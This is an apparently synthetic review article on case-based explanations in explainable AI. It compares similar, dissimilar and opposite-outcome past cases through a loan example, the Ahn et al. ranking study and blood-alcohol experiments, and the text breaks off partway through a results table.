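# Explaining machine decisions with past cases: how people value similar, dissimilar and opposite-outcome examples

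## Which past cases can explain a decision

A case-based explanation shows one or more past cases next to the case whose decision needs explaining. A bank that rejects a loan application can point to an earlier customer with similar finances whom it also rejected. A program that estimates blood alcohol can show the record of someone of similar weight who drank a similar amount. Researchers also call this example-based explanation and place it within explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Other formats in that field include rules and lists of the features that most influenced the decision.

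The query case is the case whose decision the system is explaining. A same-outcome case is a past case that received the same decision, and an opposite-outcome case is one that received a different decision. A large archive usually holds many of both, some similar to the query case and some dissimilar, so the system's designers must choose which to show. People react differently depending on which cases they see, and the cases they like best are not always the ones that help them decide well.

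### Reasoning from remembered cases

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a problem-solving method that AI researchers developed from the early 1980s. A case-based reasoner finds a similar problem in memory and adapts the old solution, rather than deriving an answer from general rules. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the method as a cycle: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. As Leake (1996) explained in *CBR in Context*, the method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the same types of problem will come up again.

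Lawyers openly reason this way. Leake gives the example of a tax lawyer seeking a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer considers cases with both outcomes from the start, citing similar ones in which the taxpayer won and arguing that they are more relevant than those in which the taxpayer lost.

Explaining a decision with past cases requires only the retrieval step. In the simplest systems, the retrieved cases also determine the decision. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes a classifier that finds the past cases closest to the query case and uses them to determine its class. Much recent work separates the decision from the retrieval. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) assume that an opaque model, such as a neural network, makes the decision, and a separate case-based "twin" searches the stored cases for one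 to present alongside the decision. A case found this way can look like the reason for the decision while revealing little about how the model reached it.

Researchers expected people to like such explanations mostly because people already reason from cases. Leake cites studies of physicians, car mechanics and people learning to program, and opens with a two-year-old who picks the turning that led to the supermarket the day before and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." The practical argument was that neural networks of the time offered no explanation and rule-based systems could offer only their rules, which a user might neither understand nor accept, whereas a past case is something that happened. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, added that the form of the explanation stays simple however complicated the model becomes.

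None of this was evidence about explanations themselves. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, noted with some surprise that hardly anyone had researched the benefit everyone credited to the method. The reasoning also has a gap. A borrower who receives a stranger's file does not know why it was chosen, whereas a mechanic who remembers an old engine knows what brought it to mind. Nugent and Cunningham acknowledged that the measure of similarity can contain much expert knowledge, and that a novice without that knowledge may miss the relevance of the case. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the example of two objects that are both red and round. The viewer supposes that the colour makes them alike, but the model has matched them on shape.

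### Five loan files

Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant who has an income of 40 (in thousands) and a debt ratio of 40%. To find similar files, the system needs a distance. A common choice is the weighted Euclidean distance, which for a query case q and a past case c is

d(q, c) = √( Σⱼ [ wⱼ (qⱼ − cⱼ) ]² )

Here j indexes the features, and wⱼ is the weight of feature j. A smaller distance means the cases are more similar. Both features are divided by 10, so each weight is 0.1. Case A below differs from the applicant by 1 in income and by 2 in debt, so its distance is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

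| Past case | Income | Debt | Decision | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 42% | refused | 0.22 |
| E | 43 | 38% | refused | 0.36 |
| B | 44 | 37% | granted | 0.50 |
| C | 75 | 41% | refused | 3.50 |
| D | 80 | 10% | granted | 5.00 |

A is the nearest neighbour. The applicant learns from A that the bank treated an almost identical customer the same way, which is evidence of consistency but doesn't show what to change. The applicant can also object that A owed more.

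That objection does not apply to E, who earned more than the applicant and owed less but was still refused. If the bank refused E, it had even more reason to refuse the applicant. E's file is an a fortiori case, a type that researchers later tried on hospital admissions for bronchiolitis.

B is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest file with a different outcome. It had 4 thousand more in income and three percentage points less debt than the applicant, which shows the applicant that approval is not far off. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, and B is a real example of such a difference. It does not show that either change alone would be enough. E and B differ by only one thousand in income and one percentage point of debt, so the decision boundary, the line at which the system's answer changes, must run between them.

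C resembles the applicant only in debt. C was refused despite having nearly twice the applicant's income, so the applicant may infer that a good salary does not make up for a debt ratio of about 40%. A hasty reader could wrongly conclude that high income counts against a borrower. Nugent and Cunningham report a similar warning from the computer scientist David McSherry that some feature values in a retrieved case may be evidence against its outcome, and that someone who sees only the case can think they support it.

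D is true but nearly useless to the applicant, who could have guessed that someone with double the income and a quarter of the debt would get the loan.

Poché and colleagues define two of these roles with formulas. A counterfactual example is the closest case to which the model gives a different answer, which here is B. A semi-factual is the farthest case to which it gives the same answer. People express semi-factuals with "even if", as in "even if you had earned 75, the bank would have refused." By that formula the semi-factual is C, although E lies much nearer the boundary.

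The ranking depends on the weights, and dividing by 10 is only a convention. Keane and Smyth describe another, which divides each absolute difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values usually spread, and adds the results. For the five loan files, that deviation is 3 for both features, so the distances become 1.00, 1.67, 2.33, 12.00 and 23.33, and the order stays the same. If we return to dividing by 10 but give income zero weight, C becomes the nearest neighbour at 0.10, followed by A and E at 0.20 and B at 0.30. This weighting is plausible, because a single cut-off between 37% and 38% debt would account for every decision in the table. If the system works that way, C is a better guide to it than A, and the close match on income that makes A look apt has no bearing on the decision.

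So the weights should reflect how much each feature affects the model's prediction near the query case. Nugent and Cunningham proposed a way to find such weights for systems that predict a number. Their program makes copies of the query case, each with one feature slightly altered, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, in which the copies closest to the query case count most. The size of each coefficient becomes the weight of that feature, and the program uses these weights to find the nearest real case. The weights have to be local because a feature's effect can vary from case to case. For example, blood alcohol rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half hour may raise or lower the estimate.

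Others measure distance inside the model, for instance between the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer. They do so because, according to Poché and colleagues, an analyst learns more about the data than about the model from distances between raw inputs. Poché and colleagues also report that no approach has clearly prevailed.

Good opposite-outcome cases are rarer in real archives than this table suggests. Keane and Smyth took 20 datasets that researchers in the field often use, paired cases from opposite sides of a decision boundary, and counted the features on which each pair differed. They considered an opposite-outcome case good for explanation if it differed from the query case in at most two features. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs met this standard. A German credit dataset, with 914 cases and 20 features, had almost no pairs that differed in fewer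 than five. Exact matching is strict for continuous numbers such as income, but the share of good pairs typically stayed very low even when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal. B looks so useful partly because the example has only two features.

The word "outcome" is also ambiguous. In a loan file, it means the bank's decision. In a prediction task, it can mean either the true answer for a past case or the system's prediction, and the two may differ. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a study that uses AI models as stand-ins for human participants, presents both in its prompt for a census task, which gives the true label and the system's prediction for each of the two nearest neighbours. A reader who sees both can notice when the system got a very similar case wrong.

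### Three meanings of "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous"

These words can describe how closely a shown case matches the query case, whether the shown cases all have the same outcome, or how varied they are.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of same-outcome example. A homogeneous exemplar is compared with the person across all the relevant features, and a heterogeneous exemplar across only a few decisive ones. For the refused applicant, A would be a homogeneous exemplar, with both income and debt shown. C could be a heterogeneous one if the bank told the applicant that it also refused a customer with a debt ratio of 41%, but left out that customer's income of 75. The two formats therefore differ in length as well as similarity, so a person who prefers the homogeneous exemplar may simply want more information.

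Outcome is a separate matter. A and E share one decision. A and B do not, though both lie close to the applicant.

Variety depends on how far apart the shown cases are. Cases with different outcomes can have similar features, as A and B do (0.58 apart), and cases with the same outcome can have very different features, as A and C do (3.40 apart).

Below, "homogeneous exemplar" and "heterogeneous exemplar" have the meanings Ahn and colleagues gave them, and refer only to the rankings of explanations for loans, diagnoses, travel and films. "Same-outcome" and "opposite-outcome" describe examples in experiments that vary the outcome by adding a counterexample to a blood-alcohol prediction, showing drawings or X-rays for one answer or for both, or giving clinicians cases for rival diagnoses. "Alike" and "varied" describe the examples in research that changes the variety of a training set.

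### Who receives the explanation, and what researchers measure

A decision subject is the person a decision is about. Ahn and colleagues give the example of Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who applies for a loan to renovate her home and is refused a few hours later. She cannot correct the decision herself, but she can accept it, contest it or change her finances. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage' (2018)* also concerns decision subjects. It derives its explanation styles partly from the European requirement to give them meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Its case-based style presents the most similar case from the training data.

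A reviewer, by contrast, makes the decision with the system's advice or checks it afterwards. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) put 98 people in this role, in a domain they did not know. They saw an image, the model's prediction and three neighbours, and judged whether the prediction was correct. One group saw neighbours from a standard nearest-neighbour search, while the other saw neighbours that were farther from the image but closer to a typical member of the predicted class.

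An applicant can use file B as a target, while a loan officer can take it as a sign that the refusal was close and may deserve review.

Researchers use several measures to compare explanations, and everyday language runs them together.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation people would rather have, from a ranking or a choice |
| Perceived usefulness | How far people feel that the explanation helps them |
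| Convincingness | How strongly, in people's judgement, the explanation supports the decision |
| Trust | How willing people say they are to act on the system's advice |
| Understanding | How well people grasp why the decision came out as it did, by their own rating or in a test |
| Decision accuracy | Correct decisions divided by all decisions |
| Over-reliance | How often people follow the system's advice when it is wrong |

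Even within one row, "useful" can mean different things. For Ahn and colleagues, an explanation is useful if it helps the person see what action to take. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, list measures from 22 studies of people who decide with AI advice, and in that list usefulness means help in completing the task. An applicant and a loan officer who both rate a case four out of five for usefulness are therefore rating different kinds of help.

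Over-reliance also has more than one formula. The simpler one divides the number of times people follow wrong advice by the number of times the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis's narrower formula divides the number of initially correct decisions that people change to incorrect ones because of the advice by the number of decisions on which the person and the system at first disagreed. It can be used only if people make an initial decision before they see the advice. Unlike the simpler formula, it excludes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

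Accuracy and over-reliance can be measured only when someone makes a decision that has a right answer. Jane makes no such decision, so experiments with decision subjects depend mainly on what people report. Researchers can check reviewers' reports against their behaviour, and the two can differ. Suppose the system's advice to grant or refuse a loan is right in 80 of 100 files. A reviewer rejects 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 10 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy is 80%, and over-reliance, on the plain version, is 50%. If the system then shows past cases that convince the reviewer to accept every recommendation, trust goes up and accuracy stays at 80%, but over-reliance doubles to 100%.

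Past cases lend themselves to this because they can be as persuasive for a wrong decision as for a right one. Suppose the applicant would have repaid the loan. Case A is still at a distance of 0.22 and was still refused, so it looks as apt as it would if the decision were sound. Nugent and Cunningham say the method's great strength is that nobody disputes the validity of real cases. But in lending, the undisputed fact is that the bank refused A, and that refusal may also have been a mistake.

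An early test is consistent with this. In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) presented the retrieved case with a text about its features and an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In a preliminary user evaluation, notes of caution on uncertain predictions appeared to damage people's confidence in the system. A designer who aimed only for high confidence ratings would therefore have a reason to leave the warnings out, even though uncertain predictions are the ones a reviewer most needs to check. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) state the general point in their title, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A proxy task is a substitute for the real decision, such as guessing what the system will answer. Raees and Papangelis similarly concluded from their review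 that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and that their trust does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

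## Loans, diagnoses, travel and films: ranking homogeneous and heterogeneous cases

Designers of explanations often follow advice that the computer scientist Tim Miller drew from the social sciences. Miller argued that people want explanations that are contrastive, comparing what happened with what could have happened, and selective, giving only a few causes. Experiments had produced conflicting results on both points, so Ahn and colleagues asked laypeople to rank six explanations of the same decision. Two of the six, the homogeneous exemplar and the heterogeneous exemplar, each describe a past case with the same outcome.

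They recruited 839 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The survey ran in three rounds between January and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. One round was for people aged 55 and over, who are usually scarce on such websites.

Each participant read one of six randomly assigned scenarios. In one, a bank's screening system refuses the participant a loan. In two others, a diagnostic tool either warns of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart, or finds no disease behind the participant's dizziness and chest pain. In the fourth, a driving app estimates that the participant will arrive at an important meeting 20 minutes later than usual. In the last two, a streaming service recommends films that either match the participant's favourite genres or fall entirely outside them.

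After answering some questions about themselves and the scenario, participants saw all six explanations in random order. They ranked the explanations by overall preference and on four values: understanding, usefulness, trust, and whether the explanation was detailed and complete enough.

Ahn and colleagues analysed 698 of the responses, about 116 per scenario. They excluded people who skipped questions, left the default answers in place, or gave the same ranking all five times. The last rule removes people who rush, but it would also remove a careful person who liked one explanation best for every purpose. The results may therefore exaggerate how often people separate what they prefer from what they find useful.

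### Six explanations of one refusal

The loan scenario is about Jane, a retiree. Its example texts describe a different applicant, a single woman in her mid-forties who has no job or income but has always repaid on time and has a good credit score. The table gives the gist and length of each text.

| Explanation | Compares the applicant with | Gist of the text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | nobody | You have repaid on time and have a good score of 750, $10,000 of credit and $20,000 in your account, but you have no job or income and are a single woman paying rent | 62 |
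| Counterfactual | herself, in a hypothetical situation | With a job and an income above 40,000 you could have had the loan | 19 |
| Contrastive, other person | a customer who got a loan | You have no job or income, whereas this customer had a job and earned 32,500 more than you | 35 |
| Contrastive, earlier time | herself two years ago | You got a loan then because you had a job paying over $40,000, and now you have no job or income | 31 |
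| Heterogeneous exemplar | a refused customer | The most similar customer had a score 150 lower, which is still good, had $1,000 more credit and was single | 42 |
| Homogeneous exemplar | a refused customer | The most similar customer had repaid on time, had a good score of 600, similar credit and a similar balance, but no job or income, and like you was a single woman in her mid-forties | 68 |

In the heterogeneous exemplar, participants read that the customer "has a lower credit score by 150", has "a credit amounting to $1,000 higher than you", and "is single". In the homogeneous exemplar, the customer has "a credit score of 600, which is categorized as good", and "is unemployed and no annual income". The text then adds, "You and the most similar case are both female and single".

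A score 150 below the applicant's 750 is 600, the same score as in the homogeneous text. Both texts describe the customer as the most similar one, and nothing else in them conflicts, so they could be about the same person. For the loan, at least, the homogeneous text gives a reader more information about the customer but no reason to think that the customer resembles the applicant more closely.

The heterogeneous text is also the only one of the six that leaves out employment and income. It is supposed to give the minimal cause of the refusal, but the applicant cannot find that cause in it. She learns that the bank refused someone with a worse credit score than hers. She could object to this comparison, much as the applicant in the five loan files could object that customer A owed more.

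The contrastive explanation that mentions another person also uses a case, although Ahn and colleagues call only the two exemplars "case-based". It describes a customer whose loan the bank approved, which is an opposite-outcome case. The results for this explanation are therefore as relevant to the use of past cases as those for the two exemplars.

### The rankings

On every value, the complete explanation ranked first and the heterogeneous exemplar ranked last. The homogeneous exemplar ranked fifth of six on trust and usefulness, but higher on completeness and understanding, where the counterfactual ranked fifth. Case-based explanations had also received low ratings in earlier experiments on whether decisions seem fair.

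Everyone in this survey could compare the heterogeneous explanation with the complete one and see what was missing. A bank's customer would normally receive only one explanation, and might not dislike the heterogeneous one on its own, even though it ranked last of six here. Everyone in the survey also received explanations, so the fact that the complete one ranked first doesn't show that it is better than no explanation.

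*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. For one system, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For a search-and-rescue system, it was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.17 with full ones. People who received no explanation were more confident that the system had behaved correctly than people who received a full one.

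The ranking also changed with the scenario. For the late arrival, the contrast with an earlier time did about as well as the complete explanation. The contrast was that heavy snow had fallen the night before, while the drivers' usual punctual trips had no snow and good traffic. For the heart warning, the contrast with another person matched the complete explanation. It attributed the risk to high cholesterol and high blood pressure and described a user without them.

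The loan refusal produced the most unusual ranking. Participants liked the complete explanation less than in other scenarios, and they most liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a customer who got a loan, an opposite-outcome case. The homogeneous exemplar, a same-outcome case, did particularly badly.

Ahn and colleagues write in their discussion that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and when the outcomes resembled winning and losing. This conflicts with their results. A contrastive explanation tied for first in the driving scenario, which was the time-sensitive one, and contrastive explanations ranked first in the loan scenario, which was the win-or-lose one. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe contrastive explanations as especially suited to both situations.

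Their conclusion that people favoured selective explanations mainly in less professional contexts has a similar problem. Participants rated the heart warning as needing more professional knowledge than the film recommendations, yet for the heart warning, a contrast that gave only a few causes did as well as the full list.

We can't tell from these scenarios why the differences arose, because the scenarios vary in stakes, urgency, subject and outcome all at once, and each has only one text per explanation. The loan contrasts may have done well because people either get a loan or don't, or because having no job is an obvious reason for a refusal.

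### Difficulty, ability and the loan

Ahn and colleagues fitted a structural equation model for each of the six explanations to find out who liked which. A structural equation model is a set of linked regressions in which one factor can affect another directly or through a third. The outcome was whether a person ranked the explanation first or second on a given value. The coefficients are standardised, so −0.10 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in a factor goes with a fall of 0.10 standard deviations in the outcome, with the model's other factors held constant.

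Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the information itself, however the system presents it. Its path to overall preference was −0.11 for the homogeneous exemplar and 0.06 for the counterfactual, so people who found the material hard were slightly less likely to put the homogeneous exemplar in their top two and slightly more likely to put the counterfactual there. In the model, the loan scenario also had a direct negative effect on how people valued the homogeneous exemplar.

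People rated whether they knew enough to understand the information about them that went into the decision. Those who felt less able were slightly more likely to find the heterogeneous exemplar useful (the path coefficient from perceived ability to usefulness was −0.10). This is the only favourable result for this format, and it may only mean that a short text suits people who doubt their ability to understand the information.

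These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.11 on its own would account for about 1% of the variation in preference. The meaning of the minus sign in −0.11 is also uncertain, because in another part of the paper higher intrinsic load scores mean that the information was more manageable, which would reverse the interpretation. Higher scores more plausibly mean greater difficulty, because the two medical scenarios raised the score and participants in those scenarios also felt less capable of making sense of the information. The paper treats ability less consistently. Ahn and colleagues interpret a negative coefficient for the heterogeneous exemplar as a preference among people with lower ability, but negative coefficients for the counterfactual as a preference among people with higher ability.

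The strongest factor in the models was germane load, the mental effort that goes into building an understanding. To measure it, participants rated how far each explanation had enhanced their understanding of why they were given the decision. One of the values it was meant to predict was whether the explanation helped people understand why the system made the decision. Because the two questions are so similar, a strong link between them reveals little about what makes an explanation good.

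People found it hardest to pick out the important information in the two longest texts, the complete explanation and the homogeneous exemplar. Yet they said the complete explanation helped their understanding most. They seem to have been more willing to accept clutter when the facts were about themselves than when they were about somebody else.

### What people wrote about comparison

Participants also explained their rankings in their own words. Three quarters (524) mentioned general qualities, most often that an explanation was easy or clear. Only 77 wrote about comparison, but their comments help explain why the two exemplars ranked so poorly. The table shows six views and the average ranking that went with each.

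| View in the written comment | People | First choice | Homogeneous exemplar | Heterogeneous exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comparison with typical or similar others | 17 | Homogeneous exemplar | 1st | 2nd |
| Likes comparison with others who had the opposite outcome | 6 | Contrastive, other person | 5th | 6th |
| Likes comparison with their own past | 4 | Contrastive, earlier time | 4th | 6th |
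| Dislikes all comparison | 13 | Complete | 5th | 6th |
| Dislikes comparison with others | 14 | Counterfactual | 5th | 6th |
| Dislikes comparison with similar others | 14 | Complete | 5th | 6th |

The 17 people who liked comparison with similar others ranked both exemplars at the top, while the three groups who disliked comparison ranked both at the bottom. An average hides this split, and a bank that followed it would never show a similar case to the minority who most want one. That minority may be small, since 17 people are 2.4% of the sample, though most participants didn't mention comparison.

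The comments are weak evidence of why people ranked as they did, because people wrote them to justify rankings they had already given. Someone who puts both exemplars last and has to explain why may well say they dislike comparisons. The table does show that the homogeneous exemplar ranked above the heterogeneous one in every group, including the people who disliked both.

People who rejected comparison wanted the explanation to "focus on themselves", because "everyone has different personal context". One person who liked the homogeneous exemplar thought that detail and comparison together would "highlight the urgency of the situation". People who chose a contrast with another person or the counterfactual tended to say they could act on the explanation.

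Another 135 people based their ranking on particular features. In the loan scenario they named employment and income 17 times each, and one person wrote that nothing else mattered. These are the two features the heterogeneous text leaves out, so its last place in that scenario may have little to do with how closely the case matched.

Thirty-two participants (27 in the film scenarios and five in the loan scenario) considered demographic features such as gender, age or marriage unnecessary or irrelevant. Some worried about privacy or profiling. "[Anything] involving demographics or comparisons raises questions of profiling," one wrote, and another said the data collected about them made them distrust the system.

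This worry had a basis in the loan texts, where the homogeneous exemplar mentions sex, marital status and age, and the complete explanation lists being a single woman among the reasons for the refusal. The counterfactual and the two contrasts contain no demographic details, which may have helped them in this scenario. A same-outcome case is especially open to this objection, because pointing out what two refused people have in common may imply that the bank refuses people of that kind.

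### Similarity or amount of information

The homogeneous exemplar ranked above the heterogeneous one, but the two formats also differ in length and in the number of features they cover, so the ranking doesn't show that people prefer close matches. In the loan example, the homogeneous text is 26 words longer and covers about nine features, compared with three in the heterogeneous text.

The amount of information can't explain all the rankings, however. The homogeneous exemplar has the longest of the six loan texts but came fifth overall on trust and usefulness. The complete explanation is almost as long and covers nearly the same features, yet people clearly ranked it higher. It describes the applicant and introduces the facts with "because", whereas the homogeneous text describes a stranger and leaves the applicant to work out the reason. This suggests that people want to hear about their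 own case, to have the reason spelled out, or both.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) reports two small experiments that come closer to separating the effect of information from that of similarity. The experiments tested semi-factuals, or "even if" explanations. In the first, 15 people compared a semi-factual such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful" with the same sentence plus a reason, such as the customer's fair credit score. They chose the longer version as more useful in 69% of the scenarios where the bank granted the loan and 80% of those where it refused.

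In the second experiment, 15 other people compared two bare sentences that gave the same amount of information about the same feature. One changed the feature a lot from the customer's real value and the other changed it only a little. People favoured the example that was less like the customer, choosing the larger change 69% of the time for granted loans and 81% for refusals.

We should not assume that this applies directly to past cases. An "even if" sentence relies on an extreme, and most of the best ones in Aryal and Keane's earlier tests came from a program rather than from real records. The participants were also choosing feedback for somebody else, and each percentage covers 240 choices made by only 15 people. Still, the experiments show that a researcher can vary information and distance separately, and that people may not want greater similarity.

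Ahn and colleagues asked people how well they understood a decision but did not test their understanding, so the results don't show whether any of these explanations helped. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that later studies measure accuracy and speed. The participants also only imagined receiving the decision. None of them had been refused a loan and had to decide what to do about it, so their ratings of usefulness are guesses about how they would react.

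Such ratings can mislead. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people took the lender's role and accepted or rejected eight loan requests with different kinds of help from an AI system. They found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these explanations improved their accuracy. The participants who imagined receiving decisions also ranked the counterfactual low on understanding, but that ranking alone doesn't show whether they failed to understand it.

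More detail doesn't guarantee more understanding either. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared text explanations, text with graphics, and no explanation for group recommendations. People's test scores and their own sense of understanding did not differ significantly between the three. If the same holds for loan refusals, applicants could prefer the complete explanation but learn no more from it than from a shorter one.

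### An experiment with four versions

To separate similarity from amount of information, a researcher could vary them independently. For the same applicant, with no job, no income and a credit score of 750, the researcher could choose two customers whom the bank refused. Neither had a job or an income, but one otherwise resembles the applicant closely and the other doesn't. The researcher would then write a short and a long text about each customer.

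| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Near customer | No job, no income, score 740 | No job, no income, score 740, no late payments, $10,500 of credit, $19,000 in the account |
| Far customer | No job, no income, score 600 | No job, no income, score 600, no late payments, $30,000 of credit, $2,000 in the account |

All four texts mention the missing job, so no version ranks lower just because it omits the obvious reason. None mentions sex, age or marital status. The short text needs at least one feature that differs between the two customers, because the near and far versions would be identical if they gave only the job and the income.

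Let NL be the average rating of the near customer with the long text, FS that of the far customer with the short text, and so on. The effect of similarity (S) and the effect of information (I) are then

S = ½ [ (NL − FL) + (NS − FS) ]

I = ½ [ (NL − NS) + (FL − FS) ]

The two add up to NL − FS. If we treat the homogeneous exemplar as the near, long version and the heterogeneous exemplar as the far, short one, this sum is the only difference we can get from the existing rankings. Suppose it were 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Similarity could account for all or none of it, or could even have lowered the rating by 0.2 while information raised it by 1.0. If the two loan texts really describe the same customer, the difference is NL − NS, and similarity does not contribute to it.

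Each participant should see only one text, as a bank's customer would, and rate it without knowing what the others contain. Participants should then take a test on how the imaginary bank makes its decisions. The researcher sets the bank's rules in advance, so there are right answers to questions such as which change would have got the applicant the loan, or whether the bank would refuse a new applicant with a job and a score of 600. The experiment could then show that people rate one version higher than the others but understand it less well.

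Two changes would make the results easier to interpret. The far customer in the table has weaker finances than the applicant, which makes the refusal easier to dispute, so half of the far customers should have stronger finances instead. A fifth group could read the short text about the near customer plus some neutral sentences about the bank's record-keeping, to check whether people rate an explanation higher just because it is longer.

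Ahn and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 106 people per group to detect a medium-sized difference. By that standard, the four main versions would need 424 people, fewer than Ahn and colleagues recruited. Testing whether similarity matters more in a long text than in a short one would usually take more people. The researcher should also write about several customers for each version, so that one oddly worded file doesn't determine the result.

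## Blood-alcohol predictions: the closest case with and without a counterexample

In the blood-alcohol task, a program predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal limit for driving, based on their sex and build, how much they drank, whether they ate and how long they stayed. To explain the prediction, it can show an earlier customer with a known blood-alcohol level. Researchers have tested case-based explanations on this task since 2003. The task suits such explanations because most people know roughly how drink affects the body but can't calculate the answer, and because each stored case has a true result to check the prediction against. Participants review a prediction about somebody else.

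The rankings of loan, medical, travel and film explanations could not separate the effect of a case's similarity from the effect of how much information was given about it. One of the blood-alcohol experiments includes a cleaner comparison, between explanations that show only the closest case and explanations that also show a case with the opposite outcome. People rated the explanations with both cases lower, even though they contained more information.

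### A case, a rule or nothing

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey ran the first of these experiments, with 37 people. As far as Gates and Leake (2021) could establish in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, it was also the first to test past cases as explanations on people. Participants saw blood-alcohol predictions with a past case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing each was. They found cases significantly more convincing than rules.

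Nugent and Cunningham expected real cases to persuade people who were suspicious of a program, and they said the finding held in "some domains". Blood-alcohol prediction may be an especially favourable domain, because readers can work out for themselves why one drinker resembles another. The 2003 result is about how convincing the predictions seemed, so it doesn't show that cases help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

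Nugent and colleagues then tried adding a counterexample, in the evaluation that linked notes of caution to lower confidence. According to Gates and Leake, the program showed a retrieved case, a description of how it differed from the query case, and a confidence figure. If that figure fell below a threshold, the program added a case with the other outcome and described how the features of both cases affected the classification. The 12 participants therefore saw a counterexample only when the program reported low confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the counterexample from the effect of the low confidence figure.

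Gates and Leake categorised 16 projects on explaining case-based reasoning and found that only five had tested their explanations on people. Two of those five were these blood-alcohol experiments.

Researchers still had a good argument for counterexamples. Two similar drinkers, one over the limit and one under it, show roughly where the decision boundary lies, so a reader can judge whether the closest case applies. In 2006, Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh found little overall effect from adding a counterexample, but nobody had compared the closest case with and without one in a larger group.

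### Four ways to present the closest case

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023) made that comparison in *Cases are King*. They recruited 110 people through flyers, mailing lists and word of mouth, paid them $8 each, and analysed the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly.

The program had 85 cases, which an earlier researcher had collected from people leaving a pub. About 52% of them were over the limit. Each case recorded the person's gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal and length of visit, all as categories. The program gave the five features equal weight, found the most similar case and predicted the same result for the new drinker.

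The invented example below shows how this works if every mismatch counts the same.

| | Drinker | Closest case | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | man | man | man |
| Frame | medium | medium | large |
| Amount | 4 pints | 4 pints | 4 pints |
| Meal | snack | snack | full meal |
| Duration | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Features that match | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Result | predicted over | over | under |

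The counterexample is the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar drinker with the other result. Anyone who knows that food and a larger body tend to lower blood alcohol can explain why the man in the counterexample was under the limit, and may still accept that the original drinker was over it. Weighting all features equally is crude, though, because a difference in frame counts as much as a difference in the amount drunk, even though Gates and colleagues identified amount and meal as the two most predictive features.

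The study tested four formats. The first showed only the closest case, the second added a small table of its similarities to and differences from the drinker, and the third gave that information as text. The fourth showed the closest case and the counterexample.

All participants judged the same 12 pub visits and saw each format three times. Gates and colleagues varied which format went with which visit. After each prediction, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave "good information for assessing the system's decision making" (goodness), whether it was convincing, and whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions.

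The experiment also varied how the program collected its facts. One group filled in all five features at once. The other two groups answered one question at a time, and the program chose each question to narrow down the stored cases. Gates and colleagues expected people who had followed the search this way to give higher ratings, but the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. Ratings also didn't change significantly as people saw more examples of a format. Each group had only about 30 members, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from following the search.

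### Lower ratings with the counterexample

The format made a modest difference. The F value, which compares the variation between formats with the variation expected by chance, was 6.94 for goodness, 5.02 for convincingness and 4.75 for trust. If format had no effect, F would be about 1, and differences this large would occur in fewer than one in 200 experiments. By the effect sizes that Gates and colleagues give, format accounts for about 7% of the variation in goodness and just over 5% in both convincingness and trust.

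Every significant difference involved the counterexample format. In the table, the lead is how many points higher people rated each other format than the counterexample format, taken as the midpoint of the reported 95% interval. The last three columns give numbers of participants.

| Format | Measure | Lead over counterexample format (95% interval) | Rated this format higher | Rated counterexample format higher | Tied |
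|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest case alone | Goodness | not significant | 41 | 20 | 28 |
| | Convincingness | 0.30 (0.02 to 0.58) | 50 | 19 | 20 |
| | Trust | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) | 45 | 20 | 24 |
| With similarity table | Goodness | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) | 50 | 21 | 18 |
| | Convincingness | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.66) | 49 | 23 | 17 |
| | Trust | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) | 47 | 23 | 19 |
| With similarity text | Goodness | 0.37 (0.11 to 0.62) | 47 | 23 | 19 |
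| | Convincingness | not significant | 43 | 25 | 21 |
| | Trust | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.47) | 42 | 24 | 23 |

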